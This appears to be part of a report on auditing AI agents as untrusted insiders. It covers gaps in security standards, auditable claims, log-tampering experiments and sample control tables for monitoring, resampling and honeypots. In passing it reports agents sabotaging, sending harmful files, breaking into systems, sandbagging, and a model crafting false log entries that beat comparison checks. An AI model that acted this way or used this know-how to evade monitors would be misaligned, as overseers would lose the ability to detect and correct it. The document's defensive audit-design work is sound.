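The best documented reason is that insiders are defined as people. Apollo Research found that most US insider-risk frameworks refer to "a person". Its examples include a section of the 2017 defense authorization act and a Defense Department instruction, while the rules for government contractors define an insider as "personnel". Apollo Research attributes this wording to the fact that only humans could pose an insider risk when the frameworks were designed. This convincingly explains how the wording arose, but it explains less well why the wording has survived, because NIST needed only a few words in an outline to extend least privilege to AI agents.

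Another partial explanation is that security catalogs exist to protect information. NIST defines security controls as measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, and the COSIS project has kept that focus. But an agent that copies model weights to an outside server breaches confidentiality, and one that sabotages code damages integrity, so NIST could list the model as a threat source without changing what its controls protect.

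The focus on information leaves a larger gap when an agent harms outsiders. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic lost no information and its systems kept working, so someone who checked only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of those systems would have found nothing wrong. An auditor could find the same gap in the AISI incident, in which an agent with authorized internet access sent harmful files to members of the public.

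Standards may also lag behind incidents. OWASP is the best evidence for this, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that their entries "were designed explicitly to respond" to risks that agents had already shown. The rogue-agent entry cites an incident at Replit, a coding platform. By contrast, Bregkou presented version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix on July 14, 2026, five days before OpenAI's own alert about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Human insiders have a much longer record, and the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* classifies 1,314 incidents. The dates are documented, but it is an inference that more incidents will lead the other catalogs to change.

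Some people writing standards had already thought of the problem, but it entered risk guidance and legislation sooner than the catalogs from which security teams select controls. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, January 2025) is guidance for developers based on NIST's AI risk framework. It lists loss of control over an AI system and a capability to deceive humans among the factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic. It also covers "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability on a test for dangerous capabilities. State laws had also begun to cover loss of control before the incidents of July 2026.

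This difference suggests that control catalogs may also omit the model as an adversary because each document leaves some topics to others. Bregkou notes that NIST's AI risk frameworks deliberately leave infrastructure security to companions such as SP 800-53. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, likewise leaves personnel controls to general security standards. Both choices are reasonable because they avoid competing rules on the same topic. But companies often handle insiders through personnel and security controls that assume the insider is human. Both kinds of standard can then miss a hostile model, because the AI standard leaves insiders to the security team and the security standard leaves model behavior to AI specialists. The division of labor is documented, but its role in this omission is an inference.

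The weakest explanation for why catalogs leave out the model as an adversary is that no agreed test exists for whether a safeguard works against one. This explanation is wholly inferred, and catalogs already contain controls with no agreed test of effectiveness. An organization can satisfy the control on insider threat programs by having a program and a team, without showing what share of disloyal employees the program would catch. In the AI Controls Matrix, the whole specification of one control is "Establish security boundaries for agents." The lack of a test is still a real difficulty. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them, and NIST's AI risk framework has a category for such risks.

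The definition of an insider and the timing of the incidents probably explain most of the omission. If so, the gap is mostly a historical accident, and catalog maintainers can close it without first solving the measurement problem.

### An overlay or new controls

One remedy is to reinterpret existing controls through an overlay. A good precedent is *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI gathered insider-threat requirements from laws, policies and guidelines and applied them to the controls already in SP 800-53. An overlay for untrusted models could do the same, treating the model as the insider. Apollo Research similarly favors having the US government adapt the testing and monitoring it already uses for cleared staff. The main advantage is faster adoption because, as NIST points out, many organizations already implement these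 controls and have processes for assessing whether they work.

An overlay can also change very little. NIST can use one to rewrite a control's requirement, set its parameters (such as how often a scan must run) or add to the discussion that accompanies it. All 11 worked examples in the January outline add to the discussion, one also sets a parameter, and none changes a requirement. The discussion explains the control, but auditors test the requirement. If a future agent overlay mentioned untrusted models only in the discussion, a company could let one copy of a model approve another copy's code and still comply with the rule on separation of duties.

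The alternative is to write new controls that name the model as a threat source. The Cloud Security Alliance has begun something close to this. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* describes its planned extension of the AI Controls Matrix to dangers such as "loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behavior". The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the project on August 5. According to TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls*, the funder Coefficient Giving supports it. The Cloud Security Alliance plans to draft the controls through 2027, test them in pilot audits that year, and publish the annex that December.

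New controls suit resampling and honeypots, which existing controls fit badly or not at all. They also require a company to say whether it has considered the threat, whereas a company can stay silent under a reinterpreted control. Their drawbacks are delay and scope. Developers would release about four more generations of models between August 2026 and the annex's planned completion, at the pace Gomez and colleagues report for major model releases. The annex is also about large-scale and irreversible harm, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it does not apply to a coding agent that quietly weakens one product, though an auditor might want to examine that case.

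The two remedies work best on different controls. An overlay is probably enough for least privilege and logging, where the existing requirement is sound and only needs to apply to a broader subject. Separation of duties needs an overlay that changes the requirement itself. Resampling needs a new control. Honeypots probably do too, because a rule written for catching intruders doesn't cover how to interpret a model's behavior.

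Developers can correct their own lists of threat sources without waiting for either remedy. NIST offers the list in SP 800-30 as a starting point for organizations to tailor, and its template for adversaries lets them add their own entries. A company could add its coding agent today and rate the agent's capability from test results. Intent would be awkward to rate, but NIST defines an adversary as one that carries out harmful activities or intends to, so harmful conduct is enough. The company could mark the agent's intent as unknown and choose controls as if it were high, much as it already does when choosing controls for its accountants.

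## What makes a control requirement auditable

After a company lists its coding agent as a threat source and chooses a control, it has to write the control down as a requirement, and the wording largely determines whether an auditor can check it. If the requirement is "We monitor all code that the agent writes," two auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether the company met it.

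### Four things to settle in advance

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy that the agent's actions must meet, and the version of that policy;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
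4. the decision rule, which determines what verdict follows from the records.

All four must be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise a company could look at its records first and adjust the claim to fit them. If it found a payment with only one approval, for example, it could decide that its two-person rule had never applied to small payments.

A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet the definition of auditable, whatever the logs contain. A claim that meets the definition may still be impossible to check if the company has lost the relevant log.

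The least familiar element is the named writer. Zhao includes it because a record's value depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly advises against ever using the word "verified" without identifying the validator, the source of the evidence, how separate the validator is from the agent, and the rule for when checking stops.

Zhao adapted the definition from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements, so most of it predates AI agents. Under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), practitioners may accept an engagement only after checking several preconditions. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the people who will use the report must have access to them. Practitioners must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If a precondition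 is missing and the client can't fix it, they must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. Both sides agree the terms in writing. They may later change the terms for a good reason, but the practitioner can't disregard evidence obtained before the change.

In Zhao's version, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Zhao leaves out sampling, the auditor's independence, and materiality (the principle that only errors large enough to matter should affect the conclusion). Without materiality, the definition is stricter than ordinary assurance, because one exception refutes a claim about "every" action. A company that wants to allow a few missed reviews has to state in the claim, before the audit, how many it allows.

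### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in a set met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in the set and that each one met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

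The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from earlier work on single actions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Auditable Agents* that one missing field can make a policy impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if a policy requires approval before a payment and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the payment was approved.

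Suppose a company claims that two people approved every payment in March. One genuine payment with a single approval refutes this. To support the claim, the auditor has to check every payment and establish that the list of payments is complete. The auditor can use the bank statement to establish completeness, because every payment passes through the bank and the company doesn't write the statement. The approval log isn't enough to establish this, because it would omit any payment that never went through the approval system.

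A claim of compliance is harder to refute when the violation is a missing action. If the log contains no approval for a payment, either nobody approved it or the entry was lost. The auditor can call this a violation only if the log is complete for the period when someone could have approved the payment.

Under this scheme, a company that loses its logs gets "undecidable" instead of "contradicted", but that is little reward for bad record-keeping. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who can't obtain enough assurance must qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw, and readers of the report will notice. A company can also make record-keeping part of the policy, so that losing a log is itself a violation.

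### One claim about email

In Zhao's invented example, a firm uses an agent to summarize documents from one folder and email them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email".

The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, which is a permission that the firm's authorization server issues. The grant must include the recipient and the attachment's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. This claim is narrower than the firm's original sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once.

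Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records deliveries. Zhao then varies what the auditor has across five states, labeled A to E.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any address. The auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration doesn't record emails. Many public statements about safeguards rest on evidence like this, such as a description of how a system is set up.

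State B adds records for one email. The agent's log lists a grant, the server recorded a person's approval of that grant, and four seconds later the gateway delivered an email with the same recipient and hash. This email met the policy, but the claim about March still isn't supported, because the auditor has to match every other delivery the same way.

State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that a user apparently clicked in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete, contains no grant for the email. The claim is therefore contradicted, even if someone really did click "yes", because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation and P-7 requires a grant. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, likewise warns that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute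 authorization". That draft replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) after an IETF working group adopted the project, and it is not yet binding.

In state D, the agent's log lists no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor can't tell whether a grant existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

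In State E, the agent's tamper-evident log has a valid signature and passes every integrity check, but it lists three emails while the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its usual path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict for that email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably have resolved this in minutes.

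### Why identical records must lead to the same verdict

Zhao proves that some claims can't be supported from some records, however careful the auditor is. The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it write their own records and may leave things out. It also assumes that other sources of records, such as the mail gateway, are outside their control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

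If the agent's log for March lists two emails, both with valid grants, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may have also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a fixed rule applied by an auditor who reads only that log must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

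The same reasoning applies whenever the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any record outside its team's control. This is always possible when an auditor has only the team's own records, so that auditor can never soundly support a claim about every action. The gateway's log lets the auditor test the claim because it includes the third email. If a complete grant log has no grant for that email, the claim is contradicted.

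The mathematics is simple, so the result is only as good as its assumptions. One optimistic assumption is that the agent's team may omit actions from the log but never invents them. Without it, more histories would be consistent with the same log, so the auditor would be worse off and the impossibility result would still hold. Refuting a claim would be harder, though, because the auditor could no longer treat the agent's own entry as proof that it had sent an email.

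The other assumption, that outside records are accurate, is more demanding. It includes assuming that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder, which would be false if an agent had used that person's password to sign in. The proof also does not establish what is sufficient for support. A gateway log is good evidence of coverage only if no email can bypass the gateway, which an auditor has to test separately.

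### Three conditions for agents

From this proof and the email example, Zhao derives three conditions on the evidence: coverage, authorization and completeness. Auditors already apply similar tests to companies' financial records, but the tests are harder to meet for agents because the software running an agent often writes the only record of the agent's actions.

**Coverage.** An auditor needs evidence that no violating action went unrecorded. This evidence usually comes from an independent record in which every relevant action must appear. The auditor compares this record with the agent's log. Actions missing from the agent's log are omissions, and log entries missing from the independent record may be fabricated.

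Anthropic had a coverage gap in a different safeguard, its filters against help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". An auditor reading the filters' log would have seen no sign of trouble, and the traffic could be found later only through the raw transcripts. A safeguard and the record that shows it was running should therefore not depend on the same switch.

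When a policy requires a person's approval, the evidence must tie that approval to the exact action. For an email, the record must identify the recipient and the attachment. For the coding agent, it would have to identify the exact version of the code, because a record that an engineer approved "the login fix" doesn't show which version they meant. Someone other than the agent also has to record the approval.

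Zhao argues that requiring a person to approve every action individually may lead them to approve automatically, and that an approval covering a defined batch is just as easy to check. Neither kind of approval shows what the person understood. This limits the value of requiring approval when the model is untrusted, because its explanations may mislead the approver, as in OWASP's cases.

**Completeness.** Companies often describe their logs as tamper-proof, but a tamper-proof log can still omit actions. The term usually means that each entry is signed, or that the log is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a hash of the one before it. If a party outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash, nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain, but the chain stays intact if an action was never logged.

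*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) separately draws the same distinction, citing a verification company's measurements of 3,413 public web addresses. The company excluded 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those had returned a file of exactly the maximum size the tool could read. A hash of a truncated file is correct and can still be signed, but it covers only the beginning of the page. The paper recommends that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why. For the coding agent's monitor, that would mean recording when a change was too long for the reviewing model to read in full.

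Current guidance on logging mostly covers what logs should contain and how to protect them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, and that deployers protect the logs and make tampering evident. A company could do all of this with a single log that the agent's own software writes. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to some high-risk systems from December 2027, requires automatic event logging but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Following either is worthwhile, but neither is enough to support a claim about every action an agent takes.

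### The Hearsay experiments

Zhao's email records are invented, and Zhao did not test the method. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence on coverage and completeness. They studied the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools on the model's behalf and usually writes the log.

They first examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log that the harness wrote. Language models made these judgments by reading the code and citing file and line. A model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified. The result is probably right, but human annotators checked the models' judgments only on other properties, where they agreed on 26 of 33.

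To test hash chains, Dai and colleagues added one to the coding harness aider and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model never made, such as a claim that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as Zhao's proof predicts, because it protected whatever the harness wrote.

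Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 logs and asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the clean ones. A majority vote of human readers caught 37%. Readers might do better against clumsier alterations, since another model could not reliably pick these out, but an auditor who has only the agent's log still shouldn't expect to notice what is wrong with it.

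The remedy was a ledger outside the harness that recorded everything passed between the harness and the model, the processes that ran, and the files that changed. A program then compared the ledger and the log in both directions. In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before doing 84 new runs across three harnesses. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean logs.

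The check for omissions correctly reported missing entries in 15 of those clean logs. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that nobody had tampered with, had dropped some of the model's tool calls from its log in 19 of its 28 runs, usually after rejecting a reply that contained several calls at once. A company therefore has reason to keep a second record even if it doesn't suspect its agent, because ordinary software can lose part of the evidence.

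The comparison did worse in an earlier test on another set of runs. On 115 altered logs, it reported 109 alterations, but with only the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. Adding exceptions after reading the logs reduced the number of clean logs flagged to one. An auditor should therefore agree on the comparison rules before seeing the logs, as Zhao recommends for the decision rule.

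The experiments were small, with five harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each. Dai and colleagues made the harness write false records while the model did its ordinary work, which is a different threat from that of an untrusted model. If a model submitted sabotaged code, the ledger and the log would both record the code accurately, so comparing them would not reveal the sabotage. A ledger can show what the agent did, but someone still has to judge whether it was harmful.

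An untrusted model might also try to interfere with the records, so the comparison should be tested against deliberate tampering. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. Under the original rules, 35 of its 100 attempts succeeded. A version repaired after the first 50 attempts caught all of the next 50, though it raised a few more false alarms on clean logs. This is encouraging, but two rounds against one model provide little evidence about how the rules would perform against more capable ones.

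The ledger also depends on an honest operator, because whoever runs it could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues compared the ledger with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the strictest test, and every copy matched. But in internal deployment the developer is the model provider, so there is no outside copy. A ledger that the developer's security team keeps would still count as an independent record of the agent team's work, but it would do less to reassure someone who distrusts the whole company.

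Storage and delay don't seem to be the main obstacles. The ledger needs to be only about 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks, although Dai and colleagues' version was larger. In a separate test by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

### "Our untrusted model is monitored"

This sentence lacks all four elements of an auditable claim. Companies sometimes describe safeguards this briefly. In a summary of one risk report, Anthropic lists "internal monitoring" among its current mitigations and hopes to improve the monitoring's coverage. That is reasonable in a summary, but an auditor would need a much more specific commitment behind it.

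A claim that an untrusted model is "monitored" doesn't specify a policy, because it could mean that a trusted model reads every output before anyone uses it, or that an engineer looks at a few transcripts each month. The claim also needs to identify the version of the reviewing model and its instructions, since a company might replace either one halfway through the year. "Untrusted" needs to refer to a list of models, or the company could reclassify a model after something went wrong.

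The policy should also set a time limit for reviewing transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of the misconfigured security tests in which Claude reached real systems took place in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Anthropic found it and three similar incidents by searching roughly 481 million transcripts. A company could truthfully say that it keeps and reviews its transcripts even if the review happens seven months later, too late to stop an incident.

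The sentence also doesn't specify which actions or what period it covers. The untrusted model might write code, run commands, send messages and give instructions to other agents, while the monitor might see only the code. Without a stated scope, nobody can tell whether an unreviewed command is an exception to the claim or outside it.

Most companies would probably find the records the hardest part. The auditor needs a list of everything the model did within the scope, the monitor's result for each item, and a record of what people did about the alerts. If the agent's harness selects what to send to the monitor and also writes the only list of what it sent, the list and the monitor's results will match even when some of the work never reached the monitor. For code, the company's central repository can serve as an independent list if all code has to pass through it and the agent's team doesn't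 control it. For commands and messages, the company may have to build something like the ledger in the Hearsay experiments.

There is no decision rule, so the company and the auditor could agree that the monitor missed three changes in March and still disagree about whether the model was "monitored". A decision rule should also cover cases where the monitor crashed, ran out of time or returned no clear answer. Otherwise the company may count those cases as reviews while the auditor counts them as gaps.

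A company could fix all of this and earn a verdict of "supported", but only on operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is harder to establish this way. Zhao leaves out policies that depend on the meaning of an agent's work, because no log field can show whether the agent followed them. Even complete records for March can't show whether the monitor would detect sabotage, since the model may not have attempted any that month. Testing this would require giving the monitor known examples of bad code and counting how many it catches.

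## The four safeguards written as control requirements

Before a company can make an auditable claim about a safeguard, it has to write the safeguard down as a control. The four control statements below are illustrations. No standards body has adopted them, and a real company would need to choose its own numbers.

### A common form

Each statement has eight fields: objective, requirement, scope, owner, frequency, evidence (including who writes it), the auditor's test, and what counts as failure. Several of these fields also appear in a method that Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes for turning governance standards into controls on AI agents. Koch writes a control as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

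κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* is the type of action, *r* is the resource at stake, and φ is the condition that must hold. The decision, δ, can be to allow the action, deny it, escalate it, rewrite it or only log it. ε is the evidence, and *o* is the accountable owner. Koch's example is an agent that buys supplies for a company under the rule that "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders". The agent is *a*, creating an order is *x*, the vendor's record is *r*, and φ is that the vendor is on the approved list. Software allows or denies each order (δ) and keeps a signed record of the decision (ε), and the procurement department owns the control (*o*).

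Trusted monitoring and editing fit the tuple easily, since escalating and rewriting are among the decisions Koch lists. Resampling fits less well, because the company can decide only after comparing several outputs. A honeypot hardly fits, because the opportunity is fake and there is no real action to allow or deny. The tuple also describes a single decision, but an auditor has to judge months of them. The eight-field form therefore adds how often the control runs, who writes the evidence, how to test it and what counts as failure.

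The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on secure software development is a good model for the auditor's test. Auditors who follow it interview the control's owners, obtain a complete list of the models built or changed during the period, check that list against training logs, and inspect the records for a sample of the models.

### Trusted monitoring at an invented company

Calderbrook is a fictional company that sells payroll software. Its coding agent, an untrusted model, handles 40,000 sessions a month. A session is one task, from an engineer's request to the finished work. The agent works in an isolated workspace, and its code and messages can leave only through a gateway that the infrastructure team runs. Neither the agent nor the engineers who operate it can change the gateway's log, so the log is an independent record.

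**Trusted monitoring (illustration)**

| Field | Calderbrook's commitment |
|---|---|
| Objective | Keep harmful work by the coding agent away from products, customers and internal systems |
| Requirement | The trusted model reviews the whole session before the gateway releases any output. If the review fails or has no clear result, the output waits for a person. People look at severe alerts within 30 minutes and at all others within one working day |
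| Scope | Every session by every model on the company's dated list of untrusted models |
| Owner | The head of security, by name |
| Frequency | Every session; a monthly comparison of the logs; a new trust decision at least every 90 days |
| Evidence and its writer | Session log (gateway, run by infrastructure); review results and alerts (monitoring service, run by security); decisions on alerts (ticket system); approved changes and trust decisions (risk office). Calderbrook keeps all of it for two years |
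| Auditor's test | Match every released session to a completed review with an earlier time stamp. Check response times for all severe alerts and a sample of the others. Confirm that an approval and a current trust decision covered every version of the monitor that ran |
| What counts as failure | Any release without a completed review; any unapproved change to the monitor; any day without a current trust decision; more than two late responses to severe alerts in a quarter |

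The rule in the table allows a review to be late but requires one for every session. If Calderbrook had promised to review only 99% of sessions, 400 a month could go unreviewed, and a harmful one might be among them. Reviewing every session can slow the agent down. If the monitor is down for an hour, about 55 sessions have to wait, assuming that the agent works around the clock. The auditor doesn't need to sample to test this part of the control, because a program can match all 480,000 sessions in a year against the reviews.

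The scope refers to a dated list because scopes change, as the scope of OpenAI's monitoring did in 2026. Until the summer, the company concentrated on internal deployments and on frontier training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader rule, which made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. After August 7, the rule also covered any use of tools by a stronger model, Astra. By November, monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). An auditor asked whether OpenAI monitored its agents in 2026 would have to test each scope for the dates when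 it applied.

Response times depend on staffing. Suppose the trusted model flags 1.5% of Calderbrook's sessions, or 600 a month, and each alert takes a person 20 minutes. That is 200 hours of work, a little more than one full-time job. If it flagged 5%, the work would take about 670 hours and at least four people. The alert threshold therefore determines how many people the security team needs, and whoever sets it will be tempted to raise it when alerts pile up.

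For this reason, Calderbrook treats a new threshold as a change to the monitor, just as it does a new version of the reviewing model, new instructions for that model, or a narrower scope. Each change needs approval from the head of security and from someone in the risk office. In an emergency, the head of security can approve a change alone, but that approval lasts only 24 hours.

Escalation also has fixed steps. If the person on call can't explain a severe alert within 30 minutes, it goes to the head of security, and the session stays stopped in the meantime. If the head of security confirms attempted sabotage, Calderbrook stops every session by that model, because all copies share the same weights. It also informs the board's risk committee within a day.

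### The decision to trust the reviewer

The operator decides whether to call the reviewing model trusted, so an auditor needs that decision in writing, with a name and a date. At Calderbrook, the head of security proposes the decision and the chief risk officer signs it. On March 3, for example, they might record that version 2.1 of the reviewing model may review work by version 5 of the coding agent until June 1.

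The record includes evidence that the reviewing model is unlikely to commit sabotage, and separate evidence that it is capable enough to recognize sabotage by the coding agent. Having both is often hard, because the models a company finds easiest to trust are usually less capable than the ones they review. The record also includes any disagreement. If an engineer argued that version 2.1 was too weak to review database code, an investigator may want to know that a year later.

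The expiry date means someone has to review the decision again. The decision should expire even if nobody has noticed a problem, just as a pilot's medical certificate does. Ninety days is a little shorter than the typical gap of about 110 days between a developer's major model releases. The decision ends early if either model changes, or if the reviewing model misses a seeded test (a planted example of bad behavior) that it used to catch. For example, if engineers move the coding agent to version 6 on April 20, the decision lapses that day because nobody has judged the reviewer against version 6.

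After a lapse, people would have to review all 40,000 sessions. At 20 minutes each, Calderbrook would need more than 80 full-time reviewers, so in practice it would have to suspend most of the agent's work. That prospect puts a lot of pressure on whoever signs the renewal. Calderbrook can reduce the pressure by starting each renewal a month early and choosing a signatory who isn't responsible for release dates.

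In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under such a rule, as with an expiry date, work would stop unless someone made the case for continuing.

An auditor can easily confirm that a signed trust decision covered every day of a quarter, but finding out whether the decision was right is much harder.

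### Editing, resampling and honeypots

The other three statements can be shorter, because Calderbrook's rules on escalation, change approval and retention apply to them too.

**Editing, resampling and honeypots (illustrations)**

| Field | Editing | Resampling | Honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Remove harmful content from the agent's work before anyone uses it | Detect suspicious work by comparing several outputs for one task | Learn whether the agent misbehaves when it seems to have the chance |
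| Requirement | A trusted model or a person edits the work. The company keeps the original, the edited version and the reason for each change | The company draws the number of outputs fixed in a written rule, compares them and keeps those it discards | The company runs honeypots on an approved schedule, tells only named people about them and records every outcome |
| Scope | Code that calculates or sends payments | Tasks that the rule lists | Every version of an untrusted model in use |
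| Owner | Head of security | Head of security | Chief risk officer |
| Frequency | Every session in scope | Every listed task; the owner reviews the rule each quarter | Every month, and before wider use of a new version |
| Evidence and its writer | Both versions and the reason (editing service); released code (repository) | The rule, with its author and date (risk office); all outputs (gateway) | Schedule and list of informed people (risk office); agent's actions (gateway); decisions (incident team) |
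| Auditor's test | Confirm that both versions exist and that the released code matches the edited one; read a sample of reasons | Compare the number of outputs with the rule; check that nobody changed the rule during a task | Compare the schedule with the gateway's log; trace each case of misbehavior to a decision |
| What counts as failure | A missing original, an unexplained edit, or released code that differs from the edited version | Too few or too many outputs, or a missing discard | A test skipped without approval, a leak beyond the list, or misbehavior with no decision in ten working days |

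If Calderbrook kept only the edited code, it would lose some of its best evidence about the agent. Removing a harmful line protects the product, but the security team also needs to know that the agent wrote it. Recording the reason for each edit matters because most edits are routine. An editor might make a thousand changes for style in a month and one because the code looked like sabotage, and without recorded reasons an investigator would have to reread them all. The stored originals may themselves be harmful, so the company has to restrict who can open them.

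The main risk with resampling is that the company misuses it. A team in a hurry could keep drawing outputs until one passed, like a laboratory that retests a failed sample until it passes and then reports only the pass. The laboratory learns very little about the sample that way. Calderbrook's rule therefore fixes the number of outputs before a task begins and names the person who set it. Storing the discarded outputs is manageable. If the rule covered 2,000 sessions a month and required three extra outputs for each, the company would store 6,000 discarded outputs a month.

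Honeypots need a schedule so that the company can't quietly stop testing after a bad result or just before an important release. They also need a complete record of outcomes, including tests that broke and those in which the agent behaved well, or someone could report only the favorable ones. The list of informed people leaves out the engineers who operate the agent because they might mention a planned test in a document that the agent later reads. The ten-day deadline is meant to make somebody act on the result.

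### What fixed wording can capture

Koch offers a rubric for deciding which requirements software can enforce while an agent is running. It has six criteria: whether someone must stop the harm in advance, whether software can observe the relevant facts in time, how precise the rule is, how little human judgment it needs, how hard a mistake is to undo, and how clear the evidence is. In the purchasing example, a rule that a person must approve orders above €5,000 scores high, while a rule that supplier rankings should be fair and open to challenge scores low. Koch leaves the second rule to careful design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The rubric is a reasoned guide that still needs testing on real deployments.

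Most of Calderbrook's duties on coverage, approvals, response times and retention resemble the €5,000 rule. The gateway can block the release of a session that has no completed review, the repository can reject an unapproved change to the monitor, and time stamps show whether a response was late. These duties are easy to write partly because Calderbrook had already limited what its agent can do, which is when Koch says rules of this kind work best. If the agent could send code out by several routes, the coverage duty would be far harder to enforce.

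The reviewing model's required ability is much harder to specify. Calderbrook could write that the reviewer "must be able to recognize sabotage by the coding agent", but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model meets that requirement. It could instead require the reviewer to catch 90% of seeded tests. This is precise, but a team could meet it by planting easy examples. Koch warns about translations that narrow a broad requirement into "a misleading heuristic", and a pass mark would be such a heuristic if there were no standard for the tests.

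The best option is probably to use the number as a minimum and add a procedure for the rest. Every quarter, a named panel from outside engineering would judge whether the seeded tests resemble the agent's real work and the harms Calderbrook fears most, and record its reasons and any dissent. An auditor could then check that the panel met, saw the tests and gave reasons, but would need technical expertise to tell whether its judgment was right.

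Calderbrook could check a honeypot's realism by mixing planted tasks with ordinary ones and asking engineers to pick out the planted ones. If they did no better than chance, the tasks would look realistic to people, but the agent might still be able to tell them apart. A rule that the agent must never suspect a test would be too strict, because models also suspect tests when there is none, as Mythos 5 did with the real people it targeted in July 2026. So the panel has to judge realism as well, and the control statement can specify only who judges it and how often.

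### Why engineering should not own the monitor

Calderbrook's head of engineering would have a conflict of interest as owner of the monitor, even though the engineers know the agent and its code best. Engineering gains when the agent delivers faster, and monitoring slows the agent down and costs money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. A manager judged on output could recover some of the lost time and money by raising the alert threshold a little, and later by exempting sessions that seem low-risk. Each step might be defensible, and the monitor could become much weaker within a year without anyone acting in bad faith.

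If the security team has ownership, a head of security who bears none of the delays may set the threshold so low that engineers spend their days answering false alarms. Koch seems right to expect people to bypass safety measures that make a system unusable. Calderbrook therefore reports false alarms and delays to both departments every month. Engineers can advise on an alert but can't close it, and the chief risk officer settles disputes about the threshold.

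A startup with 20 employees may have no security department. It could still have someone whose pay doesn't depend on release dates, such as the head of finance, make the trust decision and set the alert threshold. An outside specialist could advise on technical questions, and the engineers could keep running the software.

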